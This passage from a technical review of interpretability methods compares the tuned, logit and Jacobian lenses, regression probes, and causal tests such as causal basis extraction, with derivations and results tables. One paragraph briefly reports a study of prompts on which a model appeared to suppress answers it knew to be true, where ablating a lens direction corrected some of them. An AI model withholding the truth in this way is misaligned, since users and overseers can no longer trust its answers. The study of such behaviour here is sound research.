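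Belrose and colleagues had Hewitt and Liang's concern in mind when they trained the tuned lens to match the model's own output. This does not prevent the failure in the two-number example, where the fitted lens has the same target and still reads $s$. The model may never have learned that British spelling goes with cricket, because it gets the topic directly. The lens learns the connection anyway, because it helps the lens match the model's output. Training on that output removes the reward for being more accurate than the model, but still rewards the lens for reaching the same output in a different way.

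Measuring selectivity would not detect this problem either. A map with two weights can memorise almost no random labels, so it would easily pass a control task. Its fault is that it relies on real information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues knew that probes can rely on features irrelevant to the model's behaviour, and they also tested their lens by ablation, using causal basis extraction.

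### Regression and derivatives

The tuned lens tends to report content the model has not yet computed, which Nanda explains by contrasting regression with a derivative. If a layer represents basketball, for example, regression estimates what the final layer will contain. That estimate includes whatever usually accompanies basketball, even if later layers have yet to compute it. The Jacobian, a derivative, measures which outputs would become more likely if the basketball signal were infinitesimally stronger on an arbitrary prompt. Nanda argues that such a small change does not alter the later nonlinear steps, so it does not trigger the further associations that a strong basketball signal would.

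The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, but the explanation still applies because both losses reward any correlation with the final layer. A derivative also captures some later computation, because it passes through all the remaining layers and includes whatever they add in proportion to the hidden state. If later layers always added $0.8u$ to the output, both methods would give $u$ a weight of 1.8.

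Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the two methods agree. Let $f(h)$ be the average final hidden state, over the present and later positions, that follows from an intermediate state $h$. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of $h$, and let $J_f(h)$ be the Jacobian of $f$. The least-squares matrix is $W=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, and $f$ is smooth and doesn't grow too fast, then

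$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}=W.$$

The proof uses integration by parts to move the derivative from $f$ to the probability density of $h$. The average slope of $f$ then equals minus the average of $f(h)$ times the slope of the log density. For a Gaussian, the log density has slope $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, so the average slope of $f$ is $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the covariance of $h$ and $f(h)$, which is the regression coefficient. This is a form of Stein's lemma. When $h$ is Gaussian, nonlinearity in the later layers therefore cannot alone make the regression differ from the average Jacobian, however strongly $f$ curves.

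They can differ if $h$ is not Gaussian. Let $r(h)$ be the difference between the actual slope of the log density and the Gaussian one. Yan and colleagues show that the gap between the two maps is the covariance of $f$ with this difference:

$$W=\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]+\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),r(h)).$$

A basketball feature might be close to 0 at 90 per cent of positions and close to 1 at the rest. Suppose later layers add "Chicago" to the output when the feature passes 0.5, through a smooth switch that is flat near 0 and near 1. The regression line runs from no "Chicago" at 0 to full "Chicago" at 1, so its slope is about 1. The average derivative is almost 0, because nearly every position lies where the switch is flat. Nanda describes this situation, which is plausible because most concepts are absent from most positions.

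A derivative can also miss a feature that affects the output. If the model used the basketball feature only through switches of this kind, turning the feature off would change the output. The Jacobian lens would barely register the feature, although regression would detect it.

The theorem has another assumption, that $f$ depends on $h$ alone. In a transformer, the final state also depends on other positions. The two-number example breaks this assumption even if every variable is Gaussian, because $z$ is not part of the hidden state. To see the effect in general, let $c$ stand for everything else that the output depends on, and let $F(h,c)$ be the final state. For Gaussian $h$, applying the theorem to the average of $F$ given $h$ yields

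$$W=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right]+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\int F(h,c)\,\nabla_h\,p(c\mid h)^\top\,dc\right].$$

The first term is the kind of average the Jacobian lens uses. The second comes from the information the hidden state carries about the rest of the context. In the two-number example, the first term gives the weights $(1,0)$ for $u$ and $s$, and the second gives $(0,0.8)$.

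Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's lemma to motivate their template lens, a tool for words that span several tokens. The lens builds a direction for each word from the average hidden state just before that word would appear. They acknowledge that hidden states are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than one of them, and they say that the template lens inherits some faults of the tuned lens.

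Yan and colleagues treat the regression map as the ideal and call the gap between the Jacobian and that map a bias. They found that the gap shrinks towards the last layers of Qwen3-8B, and they use this to explain why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers. Regression is ideal for predicting the final state. For a faithful readout, however, the part of the gap that comes from unused clues like $s$ is an advantage of the Jacobian, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better lens.

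The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens also differ in their targets, since only the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present position are only mildly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts, so much of its strength comes from including later positions. But the logit lens also beat the tuned lens in those tests, so the difference in targets can't explain the tuned lens's whole shortfall. The way the tuned lens is trained is a likely cause of the rest.

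The hidden states that real text produces probably fill only a thin, curved region of the space, but a derivative also measures the effect of moving outside it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) split the Jacobian into a part for directions along this region and a part for directions perpendicular to it. The researchers expected the first part to carry most of the lens's signal, but much of the lens's explanatory power came from the perpendicular part. They think this part reflects the model's training, and the readouts may still be right. But the model's response to changes that ordinary text hardly ever causes is less direct evidence of what it uses on ordinary text.

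### Probes that decode well and change nothing

Regression has trouble with those directions as well, because it can give its largest weights to directions in which the hidden state hardly varies. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. They described the hidden states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. If a direction $v$ has variance $\sigma_v^2$ and covariance $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ with the target $f$, then with $n$ examples its weight in the probe is

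$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda=0$, so a small variance can make the weight very large. Even a direction unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Its weight is then about

$$|w|\approx\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt n}.$$

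With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f=1$, an irrelevant direction gets a weight of about 0.011 if its standard deviation is 1, and about 11 if it is 0.001. Both directions change the probe's predictions by the same small amount, because the larger weight multiplies smaller values. The low-variance direction therefore adds little error to the readout, but the probe's weight vector points mostly along it. Editing the hidden state along that vector then mostly changes something irrelevant. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, the ridge penalty adds 1.25 to the denominator, which makes the low-variance direction's weight negligible.

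Emneby and colleagues tested this in two settings. The first is a toy transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, which earlier researchers had trained on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the model must track the probability that the process is in each state, and the probes read these probabilities from the residual stream. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so no covariance could come from sampling. They then steered the residual stream towards chosen probabilities. Because the process is known exactly, they could calculate the correct output for each intervention.

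In the second setting, Llama-2-7B is given a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit reveals the decade. The probe reads the birth year from the 4,096 numbers at the last token of the name, after layer 8, using 8,000 prompts. To test a probe, Emneby and colleagues replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

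The reference method is Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which searches for the direction that works best in interventions, regardless of how well it decodes the target. In the table, probe loss is the squared error in reading the target, and intervention loss is the squared error of the model's output after the edit.

| Setting | Direction from | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
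|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the toy transformer, the least-squares probe reads the target about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its intervention loss is about 110 times higher. On Llama, the three directions rank in opposite orders on prediction and intervention. The least-squares probe's intervention loss is 13.7, the same loss Emneby and colleagues got without intervening.

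Testing on new data exposed the bad probe on Llama. The least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training names to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But the same kind of test did not expose the bad probe on the toy transformer. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe had a loss of 0.00043, lower than the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet steering with it still had no effect.

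On the toy transformer, one direction held 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Its variance was about $10^{-18}$, small enough to be rounding error, and a fit that discarded such directions would avoid this extreme concentration of weight. Emneby and colleagues also checked whether directions that have no effect separately might have one in combination. On the toy transformer, they used DAS to search among the seven heaviest directions, which together held more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. On Llama, they searched among the hundred heaviest, which held 34.8 per cent. They found no effective direction in either search.

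The case for ridge regression is less complete than the case against least squares. Emneby and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by intervention loss, so the ridge probe's good score on that measure is partly a result of selection. Its closeness to the DAS direction is better evidence, because they fitted every candidate probe on decoding alone. Variance alone doesn't explain the ridge probe's direction either, since on Llama the probe gave little weight to the direction that varied most. Control was still only partial. On Llama, an intervention loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention.

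These regression probes each predict one property, so applying the result to lenses is an inference. The result is most relevant to a lens fitted by ordinary least squares, such as the one Yom Din and colleagues fitted to the largest GPT-2 with 9,000 examples for 1,600 dimensions. The tuned lens is better protected because its short training starts from the identity map and lightly penalizes large weights. Gradient descent also changes weights slowly along directions in which the hidden state hardly varies.

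A ridge penalty would not repair the two-number example. There $u$ and $s$ both have a variance of 1, and their covariances with the output are 1 and 0.8. Their ridge weights are

$$w_u=\frac{1}{1+\lambda/n},\qquad w_s=\frac{0.8}{1+\lambda/n}.$$

The penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the lens gives $s$ four-fifths as much weight as $u$ at every value of $\lambda$. Even using intervention results to choose $\lambda$ would not help, because every candidate lens points in the same direction. A researcher has to change $s$ itself and watch the output to find out that the model ignores $s$.

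## How do causal tests check that a lens reads features the model uses?

When a hidden state holds only two numbers, one experiment shows whether the model uses $s$. Real hidden states hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody has a list of the features in them. In the first systematic causal test of a lens, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the lens's readout, then changed those directions in the model's hidden states.

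Causal tests check a lens for two properties. First, changing a direction that strongly affects the lens's output should also strongly affect the model's output. Second, the two outputs should change in the same way, so an edit that doubles the probability of "dog" in the readout should have a similar effect on the model's prediction. Each property needs its own test, because a lens could respond strongly to a direction that the model depends on heavily and still decode it as the wrong word.

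### Causal basis extraction

To find the directions a lens relies on, Belrose and colleagues adapted amnesic probing, a method that looks for the one direction whose removal does most damage to a model's accuracy. Their version, causal basis extraction, finds a whole series of directions:

1. Take a direction $v$ of length 1 and ablate it by giving every hidden state the average value along it, $\bar h\cdot v$. (Setting the value to zero could create states that the model never normally meets.) The ablated state is $r(h,v)=h+v\,v^\top(\bar h-h)$.
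2. Measure how far the ablation moves the lens's output. This is the direction's influence.
3. Search for the direction with the largest influence.
4. Search again among the directions at right angles to all those found so far, and repeat.

If $f$ is the function from hidden states to outputs, in this case the lens, the influence of $v$ is the expected KL divergence between the outputs before and after ablation:

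$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big).$$

A perfect search would find directions in order of decreasing influence, since each round has fewer directions to choose from. The real search can stop at a direction that is only better than those near it, so Belrose and colleagues sorted the directions by influence at the end. They ran each search on a fixed batch of 131,072 tokens with a standard gradient-based optimiser. Starting from the directions that the lens's map stretches most made the search faster.

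The next step is to ablate the same directions in the model. Belrose and colleagues ran text through the model up to layer $\ell$, ablated one direction at every position, let the remaining layers run, and measured the KL divergence between the normal output and the new one. This gives two measurements of each direction's influence, one on the lens and one on the model.

### The result for Pythia 410M

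Belrose and colleagues highlighted results for layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a model with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. Directions in the hidden state that had more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model.

Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a lens may be relying on spurious correlations if it responds to directions the model doesn't respond to. For example, it may use directions that merely predict what later layers will bring in from other positions. The fitted lens did this when it used British spelling to predict cricket.

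Ablating directions that barely affected the lens's output also changed the model's output. Even the least influential direction changed it by at least 0.002 bits. Part of this extra sensitivity could come from attention, because the lens reads one position, while the ablation alters all of them, and later layers can spread the effects from one position to another.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer of the model. Their overall conclusion, that the lens's directions "tend to be disproportionately influential on the model output", is milder than the layer 18 result. The test is also fairly easy at layer 18, which is three-quarters of the way through the network. Close to the output, little computation remains for a lens to leave out, so the lens and the rest of the model are nearly the same function, and a direction's influence on one has to match its influence on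 the other. The correlation of 0.89 at layer 18 is therefore little evidence about layer 5.

### Why the influences could correlate anyway

Influence combines two things: how much hidden states vary along a direction, and how strongly the output responds to a change along it. For small changes,

$$\sigma(v;f)\approx \mathrm{Var}(v\cdot h)\times k_f(v),$$

where $k_f(v)$ is the response of $f$ to a step of fixed size along $v$. The variance is the same for the lens and the model, because both start from the same hidden states. Only the response differs.

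The shared variance can produce a high correlation without any similarity in the responses. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the variance across directions, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of each response. If the lens's responses are unrelated to the model's, and neither is related to the variance, the correlation between the logarithms of the two influences is

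$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\kappa^2}.$$

This reaches 0.89 when $\tau$ is about 2.8 times $\kappa$. Variances in a residual stream do differ widely. Those of the three birth-year directions that Emneby and colleagues compared in Llama-2-7B spanned a 400-fold range.

The definition of influence should include variance, because a direction along which the states never vary carries no information about the text. But including variance makes the correlation weak evidence that the lens responds to the same directions as the model. The absence of directions that influence only the lens is better evidence. If the responses were unrelated, some high-variance directions would probably have changed the lens's output and left the model's almost unchanged.

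Li and Janson included a test that removes the shared variance. They added a random amount of a direction to the hidden state instead of ablating it, and kept the typical size of the addition the same for every direction, so that directions along which states normally vary a lot got no larger a push than others. One version used directions taken from the lens, and another used random directions. They ran these tests to compare the tuned lens with their own optimal-constant attention lens, which keeps part of each later layer running. Their lens scored higher on every type of intervention they tried.

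### Stimulus-response alignment

To test whether the outputs change in the same way, Belrose and colleagues compare two lists of changes. The stimulus is the change that an intervention makes to the log probability of each token in the lens's output, and the response is the corresponding change in the model's output. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the stimulus and response at token $i$. Let $w_i$ be the probability the model gives that token without any intervention, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the averages of the changes under those weights. The stimulus-response alignment is

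$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Belrose and colleagues derive this as a cosine in Aitchison geometry, which treats probability distributions as vectors. It is also a weighted correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means the changes are proportional, 0 means they are uncorrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. The score depends only on the pattern of the changes across tokens, not on their overall size.

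With a vocabulary of three equally weighted tokens, a stimulus of $(1,0,-1)$ and a response of $(2,0,-2)$ have an alignment of 1, because the model's output changes twice as much as the lens's but in the same pattern. If the response is instead $(1,-1,0)$, the products of the changes sum to 1 and each list has length $\sqrt2$, so the alignment is $1/(\sqrt2\times\sqrt2)=0.5$. The first token gains in both outputs, but the third token loses in the lens's output and the second loses in the model's.

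The weights keep thousands of rare tokens from dominating the score, and they can alter it a great deal:

| Stimulus | Response | Weights | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −2) | Equal | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | Equal | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 |

Belrose and colleagues ran this test on Pythia 160M, a 12-layer model. At each layer, they took the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced the part of the hidden state along them with the same part from a different, randomly chosen input. They did this one position at a time and averaged the alignment.

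Alignment rose towards the later layers for both the tuned lens and the logit lens, as it must when less computation separates the lens from the output. The tuned lens scored "somewhat higher" at every layer, a modest gap given how clearly it beats the logit lens on perplexity and marginal bias. One likely reason is that alignment is calculated from the differences between outputs before and after the intervention. The tuned lens's learned constant is present in both, so it mostly cancels, apart from its effect on the normalisation. Correcting for how common each token is therefore adds almost nothing to the tuned lens's alignment score.

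Belrose and colleagues also tested each lens on its own ten directions, so the interventions differed. This is reasonable for testing whether each lens relies on features the model uses, but it means the gap between the lenses partly reflects which directions were disturbed. Applying one set of random directions to both lenses would avoid this.

Alignment can also be high when the lens and the model move towards different words. Suppose both start by giving token A a probability of 0.98 and tokens B and C 0.01 each. The intervention changes the lens's log probabilities by $(-2,1,0)$ and the model's by $(-2,0,1)$, before rescaling to make the probabilities sum to one. B is now the lens's second choice and C is the model's, but the alignment is 0.92 because the fall in A relative to the other tokens dominates both sets of changes. Replacing the values along ten important directions with those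 from an unrelated text will often weaken the original prediction, so some of the measured alignment may come from that weakening alone.

### An unused feature that passes both tests

The two-number example shows a more basic problem. There the model's output is $u+z$, and the fitted lens reads $u+0.8s$, although the model never uses $s$. Causal basis extraction looks for the direction that moves this lens most. The answer is neither $u$ nor $s$ but the combination of them that the lens reads. With mean squared change as a simple substitute for KL divergence, the influences are:

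| Direction ablated | Influence on the lens | Influence on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Found first: 0.78 of $u$, 0.62 of $s$ | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| Found second: 0.62 of $u$, −0.78 of $s$ | 0 | 0.39 |
| $s$ alone, which the search never tries | 0.64 | 0 |

The only direction that affects the lens's output also affects the model's, because it contains $u$. Ablating it moves both outputs the same way, so the alignment is also perfect. The fitted lens passes both tests even though it reads a feature the model doesn't use.

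The search would find $s$ if the lens used $u$ to predict one word and $s$ to predict another, because $s$ would then be a separate direction with an influence of 0.64 on the lens and none on the model. Real lenses score tens of thousands of tokens, so clues the model doesn't use may often get their own directions. But such a clue can stay hidden in a combined direction if it supports the same words as a feature the model does use, and the tuned lens's training encourages it to pick up clues of this kind. Finding no lens-only directions in Pythia 410M therefore rules out large, separate spurious features, but the lens may still mix smaller ones into its readings.

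### Features that the lens misses

The directions come from the lens, so a feature that the model uses but the lens doesn't read has no direction of its own. A lens that read only one feature, such as whether a comma is due, could score perfectly on both tests if it read that feature from the right direction. Neither score measures how much the lens misses.

A full set of 1,024 directions covers the whole hidden state, including the missed feature. But once the search has used up the directions that affect the lens, its choice among the rest is arbitrary, and it may split the feature among hundreds of them. If removing the entire feature would change the model's output by 1 bit, and the feature is spread evenly over 500 directions with equal variance, then ablating any one of them has an influence of roughly $1/500$, or 0.002 bits.

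That happens to equal the minimum influence that Belrose and colleagues found. A model that is slightly sensitive to any disturbance would produce the same minimum, so the match isn't evidence that the lens missed features, but it does show that their plot could look the same whether or not the lens missed something important.

Running the extraction on the model would help, because the search would then find the directions that most influence the model's output, and a researcher could check whether the lens responds to them. The definition of influence works for any function from hidden states to outputs, so $f$ can be the model's remaining layers. This would take much more compute, because every step of every search would run those layers.

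### When the right response is a different word

Stimulus-response alignment assumes that a good lens predicts the output, which is not true of a lens that reports intermediate concepts. For example, suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It gives "8" a probability of 0.9, "6" 0.09 and "spider" 0.01, and an intervention then removes "spider" from a middle layer. A faithful lens shows a large fall for "spider", say 4 in log probability, and no change for the numbers. The model's own log probability falls by 1 for "8", rises by 1.5 for "6" and does not change for "spider". The faithful lens therefore gets an alignment of −0.11.

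A lens that already shows "8" at this layer could match the model's changes exactly and score 1. Showing "spider", the concept that caused the change, adds almost nothing to the faithful lens's score, because the weights come from the final distribution, where "spider" is very unlikely. High alignment is therefore good evidence for a lens meant for prediction, but low alignment is weak evidence against a lens meant to describe the layer.

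The model's output can even move in the opposite direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which a sentence implied a concept without naming it, such as mentioning croissants and the Louvre to imply France. The model then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept in two bands of layers, using 63 items.

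In the later band, the ablation made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. In the earlier band, the ablation hardly affected the model's answers when it was supposed to name the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the word. Inhibiting a different concept from the same category by the same amount had a significantly smaller effect. The model apparently needed the early representation of France to avoid saying it. An alignment score would count the rise in "France" against the lens, although the lens had identified a concept the model was using.

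### Cost and slow uptake

Causal basis extraction takes a lot of computation because it finds one direction at a time. Finding a complete set for every layer of Pythia 410M requires 1,024 × 24 searches, or about 25,000. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state would require about 655,000, and each step would involve evaluating a larger lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest searching for several directions at once. A researcher can also stop early, since the alignment test uses only ten directions per layer.

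Few researchers have adopted causal basis extraction. *Attention Lens* (2023), which trains lenses to read the outputs of individual attention heads, called testing them with this method "an essential step" but left it for future work. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) still listed the test as future work.

In the main follow-up paper, Li and Janson kept the two properties but replaced the search, which they found "expensive and unstable", with a single matrix calculation. They compute the singular value decomposition of $A_\ell\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $A_\ell$ is the tuned lens's matrix and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states. This ranks directions by how much the normal variation along them changes the lens's estimate of the final hidden state. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ converts the directions back to the original coordinates.

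The shortcut is approximate because it measures movement in the estimated final state, not in the word probabilities. A direction can move that state a long way without changing which words the lens predicts. The shortcut also takes its directions from the lens, so it can still miss features that the lens doesn't read. Li and Janson's tests with random directions partly fix this because they can disturb those features. If the model's output changes and the lens's output doesn't, the correlation between them drops somewhat.

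### Testing a direction's meaning

Causal basis extraction can show that the model depends on a direction, but it doesn't label directions, so it can't show that "France" is the right word for one. Emneby and colleagues distinguish these questions in their work on probes. They call a direction causally operative if changing it changes the output at all, and intervention-faithful if the output changes as it should for that change in the feature. Influence measures something close to causal operativity.

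To test whether a lens gives a feature the right meaning, researchers must predict how the output will change before they intervene. An appendix to the tuned lens paper contains an early example. Part of each transformer layer adds fixed vectors to the residual stream in varying amounts. Belrose and colleagues used a lens to read words from each vector, scored the words for toxicity, and switched off the vectors with the most toxic words. If the lens gave the vectors the right meanings, the model's text should have become less toxic.

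Belrose and colleagues switched off 20 vectors in OPT-125M, which lowered the share of toxic outputs from 50 per cent to 39 per cent when they used the tuned lens to choose the vectors, and to 43 per cent when they used the logit lens. Perplexity barely changed, so the model hadn't simply stopped producing normal text. But the method made no significant difference in four other small models, and they report no control with randomly chosen vectors. The result is suggestive for one model but doesn't support a general claim about either lens.

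Ablating the directions that the logit lens and the tuned lens rely on had a clear effect in Pythia 410M. Barez and colleagues class both lenses as mainly decoding tools and write that usefulness for intervention is "largely absent" from them. This is too strong if it means that those directions have no effect, but it is more plausible as a claim about named directions, such as the one a lens assigns to the word "cat". Work on the Jacobian lens tests named directions, with controls that the 2023 experiments lacked.

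*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied such a test to wrong answers from Minerva-7B, an open model. It took 25 prompts on which it judged that the model was suppressing the true answer, ablated the Jacobian lens's direction for the false answer, and let the model answer again. The ablation corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse, because the model stopped giving an informative answer. The study repeated the procedure on the same prompts with a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, and the direction for the true answer. Two people judged the main comparison without knowing which direction had been ablated. For two of the four conditions, the study relied on an automatic word filter, which gives only an upper limit on corrections.

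Controls of this kind test whether any disturbance of similar size would have the same effect. They don't rule out that ablating the direction for a word just makes the model less likely to output that word. This simpler explanation would account for the false answer disappearing, but not fully for the true answer replacing it in 11 cases, although the true answer may just have been the model's next most likely output. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only 25 prompts and one model.

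*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connected language models to image inputs and showed them a picture of a dog. In GLM, the largest of the models, the researchers added the Jacobian lens's "cat" direction at the image positions, scaled to a fifth of the hidden state's normal length. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases, and the model's written answers changed to match. Three other directions each succeeded at most once: a random direction, the "cat" row of the unembedding (the logit lens's direction), and the average difference between dog and cat images. These results are for GLM, and a causal result for one model may not hold for another.

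The same procedure changed at most 1 of 12 cases in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, at any strength the researchers tried. The Jacobian lens's readings were also weak in those models, even though all of them identified the animals correctly. The paper doesn't attribute this to size, because the models also differed in type and training. The tuned lens's results in Pythia 160M and 410M need repeating before anyone relies on them for a current model, because those two models are much smaller than any of the Qwen3 models.

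## Do different metrics rank the same lenses differently?

Different metrics can rank the same three lenses in opposite orders. In the appendices to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens predicts the model's output best and finds hidden steps worst, and the Jacobian lens does the reverse. In other comparisons, the lens that predicts better also does better when researchers intervene on the model, so using an intervention does not in itself reverse the ranking. The ranking seems to depend on whether a metric tests for the output or for a step on the way to it.

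### Recovering a known step

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, associations, tasks in several languages, calculations with several operations, lines of verse and misspelt words. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that is a single token. They applied all three lenses at one position in each prompt. A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the share of concepts it recovers.

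To get one number per lens, they plotted pass@$k$ against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. The area has a simple meaning. Let $r_i$ be the best rank that concept $i$ reaches at any layer, and let $k$ run from 1 to $K$. Each concept adds nothing to the curve until $k$ reaches $r_i$ and a fixed amount from there on, so for $n$ concepts the score is approximately

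$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right).$$

If $K$ were 1,000, a concept would score 1 at rank 1, 0.90 at rank 2, 0.67 at rank 10 and 0.33 at rank 100. Dropping from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers the score by the same amount as dropping from rank 10 to rank 100. The mean reciprocal rank falls by 0.9 for the first drop but only 0.09 for the second.

The Jacobian lens had the highest recovery score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop questions and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens scored below both, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and verse. At the positions tested in those two sets, the next token is a full stop or a newline, so a lens that favours the next token reveals little else.

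### Removing a concept and exchanging it

The same team then tested whether each lens had found a direction that the model uses in its computation. They removed the lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after, which gave the ablation score. On multi-hop prompts, the Jacobian lens's score was about twice that of the logit lens or the tuned lens.

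For the swap score, they exchanged one concept for another and counted how often the model's top answer changed to the one that the new concept implies. Suppose $v_s$ and $v_t$ are a lens's directions for "spider" and "ant". Put them side by side in a matrix $V$, and let $V^{+}$ be its pseudoinverse, which finds the amounts of the two directions that best account for the hidden state. The swap is

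$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the hidden state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 and 3, and everything at right angles to both directions stays as it was. The pseudoinverse matters because the two directions usually overlap, and plain projections would count the overlap twice.

At all three model sizes tested, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along either of the other lenses' directions. The swap score is the more demanding of the two causal scores because a swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular new answer, while any change in the output, including damage, counts as a success for an ablation.

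### The reversed order

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens matched the model's own next-token distribution at each layer, using KL divergence, top-1 agreement and entropy. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was worst, and its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network.

| Score | Best | Others |
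|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the intermediate concept | Jacobian | Logit second, tuned last |
| Effect of ablating the concept's direction | Jacobian | Logit and tuned at about half the KL on multi-hop prompts |
| Answers changed by a swap | Jacobian | Logit and tuned substantially lower |
| Match with the final distribution | Tuned | Logit second through most of the network, Jacobian last |

They count the last row in their lens's favour because the Jacobian lens was not designed to predict the output, and the directions that predict it best turned out not to be the ones that reveal or drive the computation behind it. The first three rows support this reading. Poor agreement with the output would not be enough on its own, because a broken lens would also agree poorly.

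The depth at which the lenses differ helps explain the table. Gurnee and colleagues give each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth. Up to about 33%, none of the lenses gives a meaningful readout, and the tuned lens's advantage in prediction comes from its learned constant. Between about 38% and 58%, the Jacobian lens begins to show intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly does not. Over this range, the directions of these two lenses go from nearly perpendicular to a cosine of about 0.7, but their readouts still have little in common.

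From about 62 to 92, the logit lens starts to find the same concepts as the Jacobian lens, and the KL divergence between their readouts falls steadily. The tuned lens's readouts still differ from both because it keeps predicting the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token.

The recovery score misses part of this because it accepts a concept at any layer. A lens that shows "spider" at layer 40 can get the same score as one that shows it only at layer 70. Nanda makes this point in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* about the version of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present position. The lens's inventors found it noticeably better than the logit lens in earlier layers, but its recovery score hardly reflects this. The concepts are probably still present in the late layers, where the logit lens can detect them too.

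### When prediction and causal scores agree

In 2023 the tuned lens beat the logit lens on prediction and, by a smaller margin, on stimulus-response alignment, so both kinds of score ranked the two lenses in the same order. Li and Janson provide a clearer case of agreement, with a lens that beat the tuned lens on both.

Their optimal-constant attention lens, or OCA lens, keeps the model's later layers running but cuts off what attention brings in. It builds on optimal ablation, a way of disabling part of a model by replacing its value with a constant. Researchers often use zero or the average value as the constant, but either can mislead the rest of the network and do more damage than the loss of information would. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does least damage:

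$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch.

The OCA lens reads the last position at layer $\ell$ by running all the later layers on its hidden state, with each attention output at that position replaced by a constant vector. The rest of each layer runs unchanged. Gradient descent finds the constants that bring the lens's prediction closest to the model's final distribution. At the halfway point of the largest GPT-2, the lens uses 24 constant vectors of 1,600 numbers each, or 38,400 numbers, compared with about 2.56 million for the tuned lens at the same layer.

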